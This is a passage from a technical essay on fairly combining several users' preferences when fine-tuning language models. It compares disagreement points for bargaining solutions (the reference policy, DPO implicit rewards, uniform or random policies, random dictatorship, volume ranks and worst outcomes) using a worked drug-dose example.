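A designer can also measure gains without a reward model. Let W_i(π) be the probability that user i prefers a response from π to one from π_ref, averaged over prompts. If π is the reference policy, both responses come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to win, so W_i is 1/2 and the gain, W_i(π) − 1/2, is zero. A win rate is an average over a policy's responses, so the win rate of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their win rates. This lets all four bargaining solutions use win rates as values.

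This measure needs fewer assumptions than a reward does. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that estimating it requires only the probability that one response is preferred to another for the pairs that come up, not the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a stronger reason to use it. They set two conditions on a policy's score. When there is only one prompt, one response and one rival, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response. The score of a mixture of policies, prompts or rivals must also be the same mixture of their scores. Only a win rate against some chosen rival policy satisfies both conditions, possibly after applying an increasing function h to the preference probabilities.

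The choice of h can change whether a user counts as having gained over the reference policy. If h is the logit (the logarithm of the odds) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is the gain in expected reward, V_i(π) − V_i(π_ref). The ordinary win rate is also allowed, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose the reference always gives a response that a user scores at 0, while a new policy gives a response scored at 2 in 80 percent of cases and at −10 in the rest. The new policy wins about 70 percent of the time, but the user's average reward falls by 0.4. For a promise not to harm anyone, the reward gain seems the better measure, because a win rate counts a terrible response as just one loss. But it depends on the reward model estimating the −10 accurately, and comparisons give poor estimates of it when nearly everyone rejects the response.

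The measured gain also depends on the rival policy used for comparison. In experiments with a small language model, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) found that one training method consistently beat another head to head but had a lower win rate against the reference policy. The preferences were not transitive, so a different rival could have reversed the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Zhang and Ranganath prove that a policy with the highest possible win rate against one rival also has the highest possible win rate against every other. This result helps find a single user's favorite policy, but a bargain between users also depends on how much each gains from a compromise, and those amounts still change with the rival.

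When a win rate is near 1/2, a small measurement error can also turn a gain into a loss. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from two of their trained models. The first model won 47 percent of the time with one wording of the instructions and 54 percent with another. Human judges preferred it 58 percent of the time. Neither model was the reference policy, but the same uncertainty would affect any floor set at one half. Win rates also need to be measured separately for each user, because a pooled rate of 60 percent could mean 90 percent for half the users and 30 percent for the other half.

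### The zero hidden in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons. The trained policy implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference. Training one such policy π_i for each user and using these log-ratios as gains from the reference policy would be a mistake, even though it looks easier still, because their zero is not the value of the reference policy.

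To see where the zero is, start with the policy that would be best for user i alone. Here β multiplies the divergence penalty, so it is the reciprocal of the β in the training objective given earlier. The policy that maximizes E[r_i] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x),

where Z_i(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r_i(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

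β log(π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r_i(x, y) − β log Z_i(x).

The left side is DPO's implicit reward. It is zero for a response whose true reward equals β log Z_i(x). Now average both sides over the responses that π_i gives. The left side becomes β KL(π_i ‖ π_ref), so

β log Z_i(x) = E[r_i] − β KL(π_i ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π_i.

This is the value of user i's regularized optimum, which is what the user would get from a model trained for that user alone minus the penalty for moving away from the reference.

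It is easy to mistake β log Z_i for the reference policy's ordinary value, V_i(π_ref), because Rafailov and colleagues call it the "soft value function of the reference policy". It averages exponentiated rewards over the reference policy's responses, which gives high rewards extra weight. The soft value is therefore higher than the ordinary value unless the user likes all of those responses equally. *Reward Auditor* notes that Z can be ignored when comparing responses to the same prompt, which is all DPO was designed to do. Bargaining also requires a zero point from which to measure each user's gains.

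The correction is simple. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_i), which is never positive. Subtracting this from the new policy's average implicit reward removes β log Z_i and leaves

V_i(π) − V_i(π_ref) = E_π[β log(π_i/π_ref)] + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_i),

with both terms averaged over prompts. In practice, the designer can sample responses from the reference policy, average their implicit rewards, and subtract the result. Nobody has to compute Z_i.

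The next table applies this to the drug-dose example with β = 10.

| Response | User 1: reward | User 1: log-ratio × β | User 2: reward | User 2: log-ratio × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 2.39 | 0 | −2.82 |
| Referral | 0 | −7.61 | 10 | 7.18 |
| Garbled text | −10 | −17.61 | −2 | −4.82 |
| Average under the reference policy | 6 | −1.61 | 1.8 | −1.02 |

Using the raw log-ratios as gains puts the disagreement point at (7.61, 2.82) instead of (6, 1.8). These values add up to more than 10, so no policy gives both users a nonnegative gain. A program that multiplied the two users' gains would choose garbled text, because its gains of −17.61 and −4.82 have a product of about 85, larger than that of any other policy. A program that added the logarithms of the gains, the more common way to maximize a Nash product, would fail because the sum is undefined for every policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky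 rule would still select a policy, but with 75 percent full answers instead of 67.2 percent.

With the correction, both users gain 1.1 over the reference policy at 71 percent full answers. User 1's average implicit reward is −0.51, and the correction adds 1.61. User 2's is 0.08, and the correction adds 1.02.

The error depends on β. With β = 20, the raw zero is at (6.94, 2.27), which is feasible, and the Nash solution is off by only about two percentage points. As β grows, the raw zero approaches the reference policy's values, and as β shrinks, it approaches the value of each user's favorite response. The error is therefore largest when β is small enough for training to move the policy far from the reference.

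The formula also assumes that DPO has recovered the user's rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that a policy is always the regularized optimum of its own implicit reward, so the formula always gives a gain in some reward. Whether that reward reflects what the user wants depends on the training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can fail. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't prevent both from becoming less likely. In the paper's illustration, a reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B is preferred to A in the only training example. Training may lower the probability of both and so raise that of C, which no annotator has seen. If the designer used the resulting log-ratios, a policy that produced C would appear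 to benefit the user.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Im and colleagues traced much of this drop to a few tokens, the word fragments that models build text from. Most tokens' log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10, so one or two odd tokens could account for much of a user's apparent loss. The researchers reduced the problem by penalizing changes in each pair's total probability, using probabilities adjusted for length. A designer who bargains with log-ratios should probably do something similar, and should compare the log-ratios with users' direct ratings before relying on the result.

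### The reference as a limit on every baseline

Even a designer who measures gains from a different disagreement point may need to keep the new policy close to the reference, for example by requiring KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ. If τ is zero, the reference is the only feasible policy. For larger τ, the limit determines each user's best and worst feasible outcomes, and it can affect users very differently.

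In the drug-dose example, suppose the divergence limit τ is 0.5. Always answering in full has a divergence of log(1/0.7), or 0.36, so user 1 can still get 10. Always referring has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, which exceeds the limit. The best permitted policy for user 2 refers 66 percent of the time and is worth 6.54 to them. The limit lowers the best value user 2 can get by more than a third but doesn't affect user 1's, because the reference policy already gave user 1 much of what they want.

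This has little effect on a bargain measured from the reference policy. The Nash solution stays at 71 percent full answers. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises from 67.2 to 70.1 percent, since user 2 now has less to hope for. The effect on the other baselines is larger:

- The worst permitted outcomes are −1.69 for user 1 and −0.85 for user 2, instead of −10 and −2. Measured from there, the Nash solution is about 46 percent full answers instead of 10.
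- The status quo policy has a divergence of 0.86, so it is no longer permitted. It gives user 2 a value of 8, which no permitted policy can match, so individual rationality can't be satisfied at all.

By contrast, the reference policy satisfies every such limit, however tight. This is an advantage in a baseline, but it arises because the designer defined the limit relative to that policy.

### What methods for several groups do with it

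Recent methods for training on several groups' preferences use the reference policy mainly as a constraint. They often also need a zero point for measuring gains, which they set in other ways.

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) set a minimum target for each group on a weighted combination of objectives such as safety and helpfulness. Training then moves the model's list of expected rewards as close as possible to satisfying every group's target. A penalty based on the reference policy lowers every objective's score by the same amount. To set the zero point of the rewards, they assume that all objectives have the same expected reward C under some known base policy. If that base policy were the reference and C were 0, the reference would serve as the disagreement point. But their rewards run from 0 to some maximum, so C is normally positive, and zero lies below the base policy's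 expected reward on every objective. C then has the same effect as the constant that Zhong and colleagues added to every party's reward.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximize one population's reward while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum reward. Their reference policy generates the responses that people compare, and a penalty keeps the new policy near it. The minimum is an absolute number, J_min, which they explain has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of the protected group's rewards. They mention requiring a certain improvement over the reference policy instead, which unknown offsets in the rewards would not affect, but they describe this as a different constraint and don't adopt it. Setting the required improvement to zero would make the reference policy the disagreement point for that group.

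Setting such a floor is not the same as bargaining, however. If user 2 in the drug-dose example were the protected group, with a floor of 1.8 and no penalty, the result would be (8.2, 1.8), the same one-sided outcome that the relative utilitarian rule gave with a floor.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also maximizes one objective and sets thresholds, here between 0 and 1, for the others. It compares policies by how often each objective favors them over a comparison policy μ, and uses the reference policy only for regularization. If a designer used the reference as μ and required a win rate of at least one half on every objective, the thresholds would impose individual rationality, measured in win rates.

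A third approach compares each group's welfare with the best it could have had. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model use a different policy for each group. All policies must stay within a fixed divergence of the reference, and each group's comparator is the single policy within that limit that is best for the group. For every group, the method bounds the ratio of the group's welfare under the comparator to the welfare it actually gets. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

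The reference policy affects this guarantee only by limiting what is feasible, but the ratio depends on which utility level counts as zero. Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1. If a group could get 0.5 and gets 0.25, the ratio is 2. If the reference policy was already worth 0.2 to the group and the designer counts only gains above that, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.05, or 6. A small ratio measured from 0 therefore doesn't show that a group received much of the improvement that fine-tuning made possible. The approach builds on *Distortion of AI Alignment*, in which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang found that limiting how far the trained policy can move from the reference can make the guarantees for standard training much worse. The ratio can even be unbounded, depending on how annotators' comparison pairs are sampled.

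*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) applies bargaining to a text instead of a policy. It prompts a language model with each participant's opinion and scores a draft by how likely the prompted model is to write it. A reference model proposes the next words, which limits the possible statements, but the scores are log-likelihoods, not log-ratios. This can change which statement wins. In the paper's toy example about energy, a call for "a diverse portfolio" has likelihoods of 0.56 and 0.63 for the two participants, and "wait and see" has 0.1 for both, so the egalitarian rule chooses the portfolio. But if the reference model gave the portfolio a probability of 0.5 and "wait and see" a probability of 0.05, dividing by the reference probabilities would favor "wait and see", which both participants' models make twice as likely. Log-likelihoods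 favor statements that are common anyway, while log-ratios favor statements that the participants' opinions make more likely, even if they remain unlikely. Neither is obviously a measure of agreement. Blair and Larson compared length-adjusted log-likelihoods with ratings from 42 people and found a positive correlation, which they called somewhat low.

### Who starts ahead

The main objection to the reference policy is that it favors some users before the bargaining begins. Its behavior comes from whatever text was available for pretraining and from the developer's earlier choices of examples and annotators. Suppose the reference in the drug-dose example had given 20 percent full answers and 70 percent referrals, instead of the reverse. The Nash solution would then be 21 percent full answers instead of 71, although neither user's preferences would have changed. The makeup of a dataset seems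 a poor reason to give user 1 those 50 percentage points of full answers.

When the training penalty is also present, the reference policy affects the outcome through both the penalty and the disagreement point. Vojnovic and Yun show that ordinary preference training produces a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and a distribution derived from the rewards, with weights of 1 and 1/β respectively. The reference therefore acts like an extra voter, one with little influence when β is small. But the disagreement point doesn't contain β, so any head start it creates remains however weak the penalty becomes.

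The bargain divides only the improvement over the reference policy, and everyone shares in it. But defending the reference policy on this ground assumes that users are entitled to what it already gave them, which is the point in dispute. Using an earlier checkpoint as the reference can reduce the influence of the developer's tuning, but the influence of the pretraining text remains, and the developer still picks the checkpoint. Some critics would reject any baseline that already reflects a compromise between the users, which is an argument for a uniform or random policy.

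A second objection is that nobody would receive the reference policy if there were no agreement. An intermediate checkpoint usually never reaches the public, and if the fine-tuning failed, the company would probably keep its current product running. "No worse off than under the reference" therefore compares users' situation with one they were never going to be in. The objection isn't fatal, because no baseline for this problem describes a real breakdown of talks, but it does limit what the reference is good for. The reference is the right baseline for finding out whether a particular round of training hurt anyone, because it isolates the effect of that round, but it is much less suitable for deciding what users owe each other.

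The seriousness of the head start depends on whose views the reference reflects. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The overall mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Both kinds of model reflected the views of people over 65 poorly. Using a tuned model rather than a base model as the reference could therefore change which users start ahead. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its specific findings are weak evidence about a checkpoint from 2026.

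Earlier tuning can also move a reference toward an answer that no group likes best. Shirali and colleagues used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated which answer training on pooled comparisons would favor. It was "not too likely", which was each group's second or third choice. Modestly changing which alternatives the annotators were assumed to see produced a different winner. They did not test a trained model, but the calculation suggests that some of a tuned reference's leanings come from how an earlier team happened to collect its data.

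A designer can check for a head start by calculating what fraction of the way the reference policy is from each user's worst outcome to their best. These fractions don't depend on the unknown constants or the units of reward. In the drug-dose example, the reference policy is 80 percent of the way from worst to best for user 1 but only 32 percent for user 2.

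## Measuring gains from a uniform or random policy

A designer who objects to the reference policy's head start can measure gains from a policy that reflects neither users' tastes nor earlier developers' choices. The simplest such policy gives every response on a list the same probability. In the drug-dose example, swapping the reference policy's shares of full answers and referrals moved the Nash solution from 71 percent full answers to 21 percent. With the uniform baseline, the solution is 36.7 percent full answers whatever model the developer started with. The uniform baseline also tends to leave everyone something to gain, because most lists include responses nobody wants.

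A designer could also draw a whole policy at random, with every combination of response probabilities equally likely. For a single prompt and a fixed list of responses, this gives the same disagreement point, because the average of all those policies gives each response the same probability. In the example, both versions are worth (0, 2.67). Random dictatorship picks a user at random, each equally likely, and uses that user's favorite policy. It's worth (5, 5), since each user gets their way half the time.

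### An uninformed baseline for predictions

*Maximin Relative Improvement* defends an uninformed baseline in detail, though for predictors rather than language models. The researchers apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to groups of people who share one predictor. A group's room for improvement is the gap between its average error under a baseline predictor, f_0, and under the predictor best for that group alone. The researchers recommend using the overall average as f_0 when predicting a number such as income, and they use the overall rate for a yes-or-no outcome. Someone who knew nothing about a particular person would make the same prediction, so the gap measures how much the available information could help the group.

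The researchers argue that a designer must fix f_0 before the bargaining starts and shouldn't choose it by optimizing over the same predictors. They consider a predictor trained on everyone's pooled data generally unsuitable because it already embodies a compromise between the groups. Each group's room for improvement would then mix the value of the information with the effects of that compromise, and a group that was happy with the compromise would have no reason to bargain. The researchers would accept an existing model that uses less information, as long as it clearly represents the situation before the change. In their view, changing the baseline defines a different bargaining problem and isn't a robustness check on the original one.

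The worry about mixing things up applies to language models too, since a tuned reference policy is a compromise of this kind. The worry about incentives matters less, because no user is present at the bargain and so nobody can refuse to take part. A new baseline does make a new problem, but a designer choosing between several plausible baselines still needs to know how much the answer depends on the choice.

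Their experiments show how unequal two groups' room for improvement can be when measured from an uninformed baseline. Using 2018 census survey data, they predicted the incomes of full-time workers in each of the 50 US states. They grouped the workers by sex or by race and used one of four facts about each worker: age, education, marital status, or head-of-household status. For each of the 400 combinations of state, grouping, and fact, they divided one group's room for improvement by the other's. The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27 percent of cases, and in 26 percent one group had more than twice as much room as the other.

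Rules that compare raw errors do badly when groups' room for improvement is this unequal. In the earlier North Dakota example, where the researchers predicted income from age, minimax regret left white workers well below the baseline. When they used education to predict the incomes of men and women in the same state, it gave women 58 percent of their possible improvement and men −28 percent. In Hawaii, where age is far more informative about white workers' incomes, it gave white workers 78 percent and non-white workers 24 percent. Using all four facts together narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

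These are prediction tasks, and the researchers mention language models only as a direction for future work. Even in their setting, the overall average isn't completely neutral, because the best single guess for the pooled population is closer to the larger group's average. If nine workers in ten belong to one group, the overall average is nine times as far from the smaller group's average as from the larger group's, or 81 times as far in squared error. Some of the non-white workers' extra room for improvement in North Dakota may come from this difference and not from age. A designer could avoid the problem by averaging the two groups' averages. Answers to a question about drug doses can't be averaged the way incomes can, so a designer has to build the uninformed baseline from a list of responses.

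### Gibberish and paraphrases

The list could contain every possible text up to some length, but almost all of these texts are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. Picking each token at random would also almost always produce gibberish, and the texts would average about 100,000 tokens because the token that ends a response is as unlikely as any other.

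A uniform baseline over all texts is therefore almost the same as always producing garbled text. In the drug-dose example, let g be the garbled share of the list, and let full answers and referrals each make up half of the rest. The baseline is then worth (5 − 15g, 5 − 7g), and user 1's Nash value is 5 − 4g. With no garbled text on the list, the model answers in full 50 percent of the time. With one third garbled, it does so 36.7 percent of the time, and as g approaches 1, the rate falls to 10 percent. User 1 loses out because user 1 dislikes garbled text more than user 2 does. Users' dislike of garbled text is a strange basis for deciding how often a model should explain drug doses, especially since nobody proposes to deploy a model that produces such text.

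Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, defend a condition that rules this out. They treat moral theories as bargainers to work out how a person who is unsure which theory is right should act. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is choosing between cash transfers, a campaign for veganism and disease control when someone proposes a fourth option, injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. Cash transfers are better than the rat experiment under both theories the grant-maker takes seriously. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the fourth option shouldn't affect the choice between the other three, and they object to disagreement points that it shifts, because the shift may change that choice. Garbled text shifts the uniform baseline in the same way, even though both users prefer a full answer.

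A designer could instead write a short list of sensible responses, but the baseline would then depend on how many versions of each response the list includes. Suppose the list has four paraphrases of the referral, one full answer and one garbled text. The uniform baseline moves from (0, 2.67) to (0, 6.33), and user 1's Nash value falls from 3.67 to 1.83. With four paraphrases of the full answer and one referral, the baseline is (5, 1.33) and user 1 gets 6.83. The share of full answers is 18 percent with the first list and 68 percent with the second, although the users' preferences are the same and the paraphrases offer them nothing new. Philosophers know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability and so produces results that depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

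The problem is worse with real responses, because a 300-token explanation can be worded in far more ways than a 20-token refusal. Even without gibberish, a uniform baseline over texts would favor users who like long answers. The designer could group responses by meaning and give each group the same probability, but would then have to decide whether a referral with a helpline number has the same meaning as one without. Sampling the list from a language model avoids that decision, but the model's usual responses would then appear most often, which in effect makes the reference policy the baseline again.

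A designer who uses a uniform baseline over responses has to choose between a list of responses so long that the baseline is gibberish and one so short that its wording affects the result. This baseline seems defensible only where everyone already agrees on the options, as with a fixed menu of three tones of voice.

### Giving each user an equal chance of control

Random dictatorship avoids most of these problems. Garbled text is nobody's favorite response, so adding it to the list changes nothing. Each user likes all four paraphrases of the referral equally, so the lottery is still worth (5, 5) whichever one user 2 picks. Random dictatorship also doesn't need a common reward scale, because it gives users equal chances rather than equal amounts of reward.

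Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest random dictatorship as one possible disagreement point, alongside the worst outcomes and an outside default such as doing nothing, but they don't choose between them. In their version of random dictatorship, each theory's chance of being picked equals the person's credence in it, so splitting a theory into two copies that share its credence doesn't affect the lottery. It doesn't affect the Nash solution either, if each gain in the product is raised to the power of its theory's credence. When the bargainers are groups of users, the equivalent is to make each group's chance proportional to its membership. If every group got the same chance, a group could increase its influence by splitting in two.

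They also prove that when two theories disagree about which of two options is better, the Nash solution measured from the worst outcomes is the same as random dictatorship. The drug-dose example without garbled text is such a case. The worst outcomes are worth (0, 0), and the Nash solution is (5, 5). Once garbled text is available, the worst-outcome baseline gives 10 percent full answers, while random dictatorship still gives 50 percent.

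Since (5, 5) is already on the Pareto frontier, no further bargain can help both users. By the standard in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, (5, 5) is a bad baseline because it's already a compromise. But when two users want opposite things and no response suits both, an even split is a reasonable outcome.

Bargaining from random dictatorship leads to a good compromise when one exists. Suppose the model can also give a general dose range and advise seeing a doctor, and each user values this response at 7. The lottery is still worth 5 to each user, but the Nash solution is now to give this response every time, which is worth 7 to each.

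Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, build a fuller theory on a similar idea. They give each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the resources can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket for control of the decision. The theories can then make deals before the draw.

In one of their cases, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another, and a rescuer who is equally torn between two theories can fully block only one shaft. One theory counts all the animals equally, while the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A lottery that gives each theory an even chance of deciding is worth 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Leaving both shafts open, which saves some of each species, is worth 16 and 8, so both theories prefer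 it to the lottery. The lottery would never select this option, because neither theory ranks it first.

People object to the randomness itself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that someone who wants to divide a donation between two charities would be just as happy to flip a coin for the whole sum. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a person with 10 percent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others. Under their lottery, this person would push him 10 percent of the time. One of the three coauthors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

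The first worry matters less for a language model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention in a footnote that if many people each flipped a coin, the total donations would be divided anyway. They set this point aside because it concerns coordination between people. But a model that answers millions of questions does divide its responses this way, although a user who asks only once still gets a single answer.

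The trolley problem does carry over. If 2 percent of users want help with harming others, the lottery gives them control 2 percent of the time, which lowers everyone else's disagreement value. The designer can forbid some policies in advance, but that restriction needs its own justification. As an alternative, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest taking the action the lottery is most likely to select. If users had no deal to make, this would give the largest group its favorite response every time, even if that group made up only 51 percent of users.

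Kaczmarek and colleagues' reply to another objection is more useful for language models. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution can change when someone bargains over several choices together instead of one at a time, and they consider every grouping arbitrary except the one that includes all choices. The reply is that the options should be the plans a person can decide on at that moment. A developer decides on a whole policy at once, so this favors a single bargain covering all prompts.

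It is uncertain how much this literature supports bargaining. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximizing expected value across theories. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which approach is better.

### When the lottery isn't neutral

Random dictatorship is well defined only if each user has a single favorite, or if the other users don't care which favorite the selected user chooses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this in a footnote and set it aside, but it brings back the paraphrase problem. Suppose the model can end a full answer with a referral. User 1 values the answer with the referral at 10, the same as a plain full answer, while user 2 values it at 4 instead of 0. If user 1 would pick the plain answer, the lottery is worth (5, 5) and the Nash solution is (6.67, 6). If user 1 would pick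 the answer with the referral, the lottery is worth (5, 7), which is already on the frontier. User 1 therefore gets 6.67 instead of 5 by picking the plain answer, which leaves user 2 worse off, even though user 1 values the two answers equally.

Breaking the tie at random makes paraphrases matter again. With one version of each full answer, user 1's Nash value is 5.83, but with four paraphrases of the plain one it's 6.33. A better method is to let the other user break the tie. With more users, the designer can put them in a random order and let each in turn narrow the remaining answers to their favorites. Economists call this random serial dictatorship. Learned rewards almost never tie exactly, so the designer would also have to treat very small differences as ties to keep noise in the reward model from determining what user 1 picks.

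A limit on divergence from the reference policy causes a different problem. Under the earlier limit of 0.5, user 1 can still get a full answer every time, but user 2's best permitted policy is worth only 6.54 to user 2 and about 2.8 to user 1. An even lottery between these two policies is worth about 6.4 to user 1 and 3.3 to user 2, and the Nash solution measured from it is 66 percent full answers instead of 50. The limit therefore restores most of the advantage that user 1 had when gains were measured from the reference policy.

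The designer can avoid this by finding each user's favorite policy without the limit. In this example, that gives (5, 5) again, and a policy that splits its responses evenly between full answers and referrals is within the limit. But a limit below about 0.29 would exclude that policy, and no permitted policy could then give both users their expected payoffs from the lottery.

### Ranking policies by volume

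Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid depending on the scale of users' rewards without choosing a disagreement point. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies then form a geometric shape, so any set of policies has a volume. A policy's rank for a user is the share of the total volume taken up by policies the user likes no better than that policy. Changing the units or the zero of a user's rewards doesn't change the ranks.

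They use these ranks to adapt several voting rules, including the proportional veto core, which lets any fraction of the users veto the same fraction of the policies. A group with 60 percent of the users can block a policy if every member prefers the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 40 percent of the volume. To find a policy that no group can block, each of the n users in turn removes the policies they like least, up to about 1/n of the total volume. The algorithm then picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

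Another of their rules, max-quantile, picks the policy that maximizes the lowest rank any user gives it. However many users there are, the policy at the center of the shape has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, for every user. For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, that center is the uniform policy. It ignores everyone's preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues use it to prove that this rank is always achievable, then search for a better policy.

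The researchers tested the rules in a simulation in which ten agents, whose rewards had very different scales, disagreed about which of five warehouses to inspect. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that every agent did equally well relative to their own worst and best outcomes. The max-quantile rule scored 0.06, compared with 0.20 for maximizing total reward and 0.21 for maximizing the worst-off agent's raw reward. Using ranks instead of raw rewards therefore protected agents from differences in scale.

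However, the ranks still depend on a uniform distribution. Alamdari and colleagues explain that a set's share of the volume is the probability that a policy drawn uniformly at random is in it. As with a uniform baseline, someone has to decide what "uniformly" means. The researchers measure volume in terms of how often a policy takes each action. Earlier work on training shared models, which inspired their method, measured it in the space of models, where the same set of behaviors could have a different volume.

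Adding paraphrases to the list also changes the volumes. In the drug-dose example, the veto core allows any mixture with up to 77 percent full answers when the list has one version of each response, and up to 34 percent when it has four paraphrases of the referral. The next table compares the max-quantile rule with the Nash rule measured from the uniform baseline. Random dictatorship gives 50 percent full answers for every list in the table.

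| Responses on the list | Uniform baseline | Full answers, Nash | Full answers, max-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, referral | (5, 5) | 50% | 50% |
| Full answer, referral, garbled text | (0, 2.67) | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Same, with four referrals | (0, 6.33) | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Same, with four full answers | (5, 1.33) | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| Full answer, referral, 100 garbled texts | (−9.71, −1.86) | 10.8% | 37.6% |

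With 100 garbled texts on the list, almost every random policy is mostly gibberish. At the max-quantile solution, fewer than one policy in 10^50 would be better for either user. Alamdari and colleagues estimated ranks in their simulation from 500,000 random policies. Such a sample would contain no better policy here and couldn't distinguish this solution from many others, so the designer would need an exact formula.

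The example is simple enough to have one. Suppose there are N garbled texts and the policy gives full answers with probability p. The share of policies that user 1 prefers to it is (1 − p)^(N+1) / 2^N, and the share that user 2 prefers is p^(N+1) × (5/6)^N. The max-quantile rule makes these shares equal, so

((1 − p) / p)^(N+1) = (5/3)^N.

As N grows, p approaches 37.5 percent, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when gains are measured from each user's worst outcome. With enough gibberish on the list, ranking policies by volume has the same effect in this example as scaling each user's rewards by the range between their worst and best outcomes.

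## Measuring gains from each user's worst outcome

A designer can also measure each user's gain relative to the worst outcome that any feasible policy could give that user. In the drug-dose example, the worst outcome for each user is garbled text, so the disagreement point is (−10, −2).

This baseline doesn't depend on what the developer trained earlier, what people use now, or how many paraphrases of a referral are on a list. The unknown constant in each user's rewards cancels, as it does with a policy baseline. Nobody can fall below their worst outcome, so every user's gain is at least zero under every policy, and individual rationality rules out no policies. The whole frontier, from 0 to 100 percent full answers, remains available, which a designer should want if no user is entitled to anything before the bargain starts.

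### Where the baseline comes from

Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, adapted Nash's product to rank options for a society. A society has no breakdown of talks from which to measure gains, so they assumed an origin, a state as bad as anyone can imagine for every individual. They then multiplied people's gains over that origin. The origin stays the same when the list of options changes, so adding a bad option can't alter the ranking of the others.

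Relative utilitarianism has no fixed origin, because each person's scale runs from their own worst alternative to their own best. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, explain this scaling through a trade-off between people. Suppose a planner could move one percentage point of probability from a user's worst response to that user's best without affecting anyone else. The rule counts this shift equally for every user, although in the drug-dose example it is worth 0.2 points to user 1 and 0.12 to user 2. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, describes the setting as close to a bargaining problem, but with no special importance given to any disagreement point. The worst outcome still matters because it sets one end of the range that determines each person's weight.

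### Products of raw rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains one agent on several reward functions at once. Researchers often maximize a product of raw positive rewards, which sets the disagreement point at zero without justification. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the product, or an increasing function of it, is the only fairness measure that meets four conditions based on Kaneko and Nakamura's. Under one of these conditions, a comparison between two policies depends only on the ratio of each agent's values under them. These ratios depend on where zero is, so a designer can't use the theorem to choose the zero point.

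The bottom of a reward scale needn't be anyone's worst outcome either. Suppose a developer converts both users' rewards in the drug-dose example from a −10 to 10 scale to a 0 to 1 scale. Garbled text then scores 0 for user 1 but 0.4 for user 2. Maximizing the product of these scores gives 50 percent full answers, because both users' gains are still measured from −10. Scaling each user's rewards by that user's own range before maximizing the product gives 10 percent full answers.

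In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) favor the geometric mean of users' rewards partly because nobody has to tune the relative scales. Changing the units of one user's rewards doesn't affect which policy has the highest geometric mean, but moving the zero point can. They criticize the plain sum for preferring a policy worth 10 to one user and 0 to the other over a policy worth 4 to each. If both users' rewards were 10 points higher, the geometric mean would also favor the first policy, because the product of the two rewards would be 200 for the first and 196 for the second.

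They also compute the geometric mean separately for each episode and then average, so an episode that leaves any user at zero scores zero. If each response were an episode and gains were measured from each user's worst outcome, the drug-dose model would always give a referral, because a referral would score √(10 × 12), or about 11, and a full answer √(20 × 2), or about 6.3.

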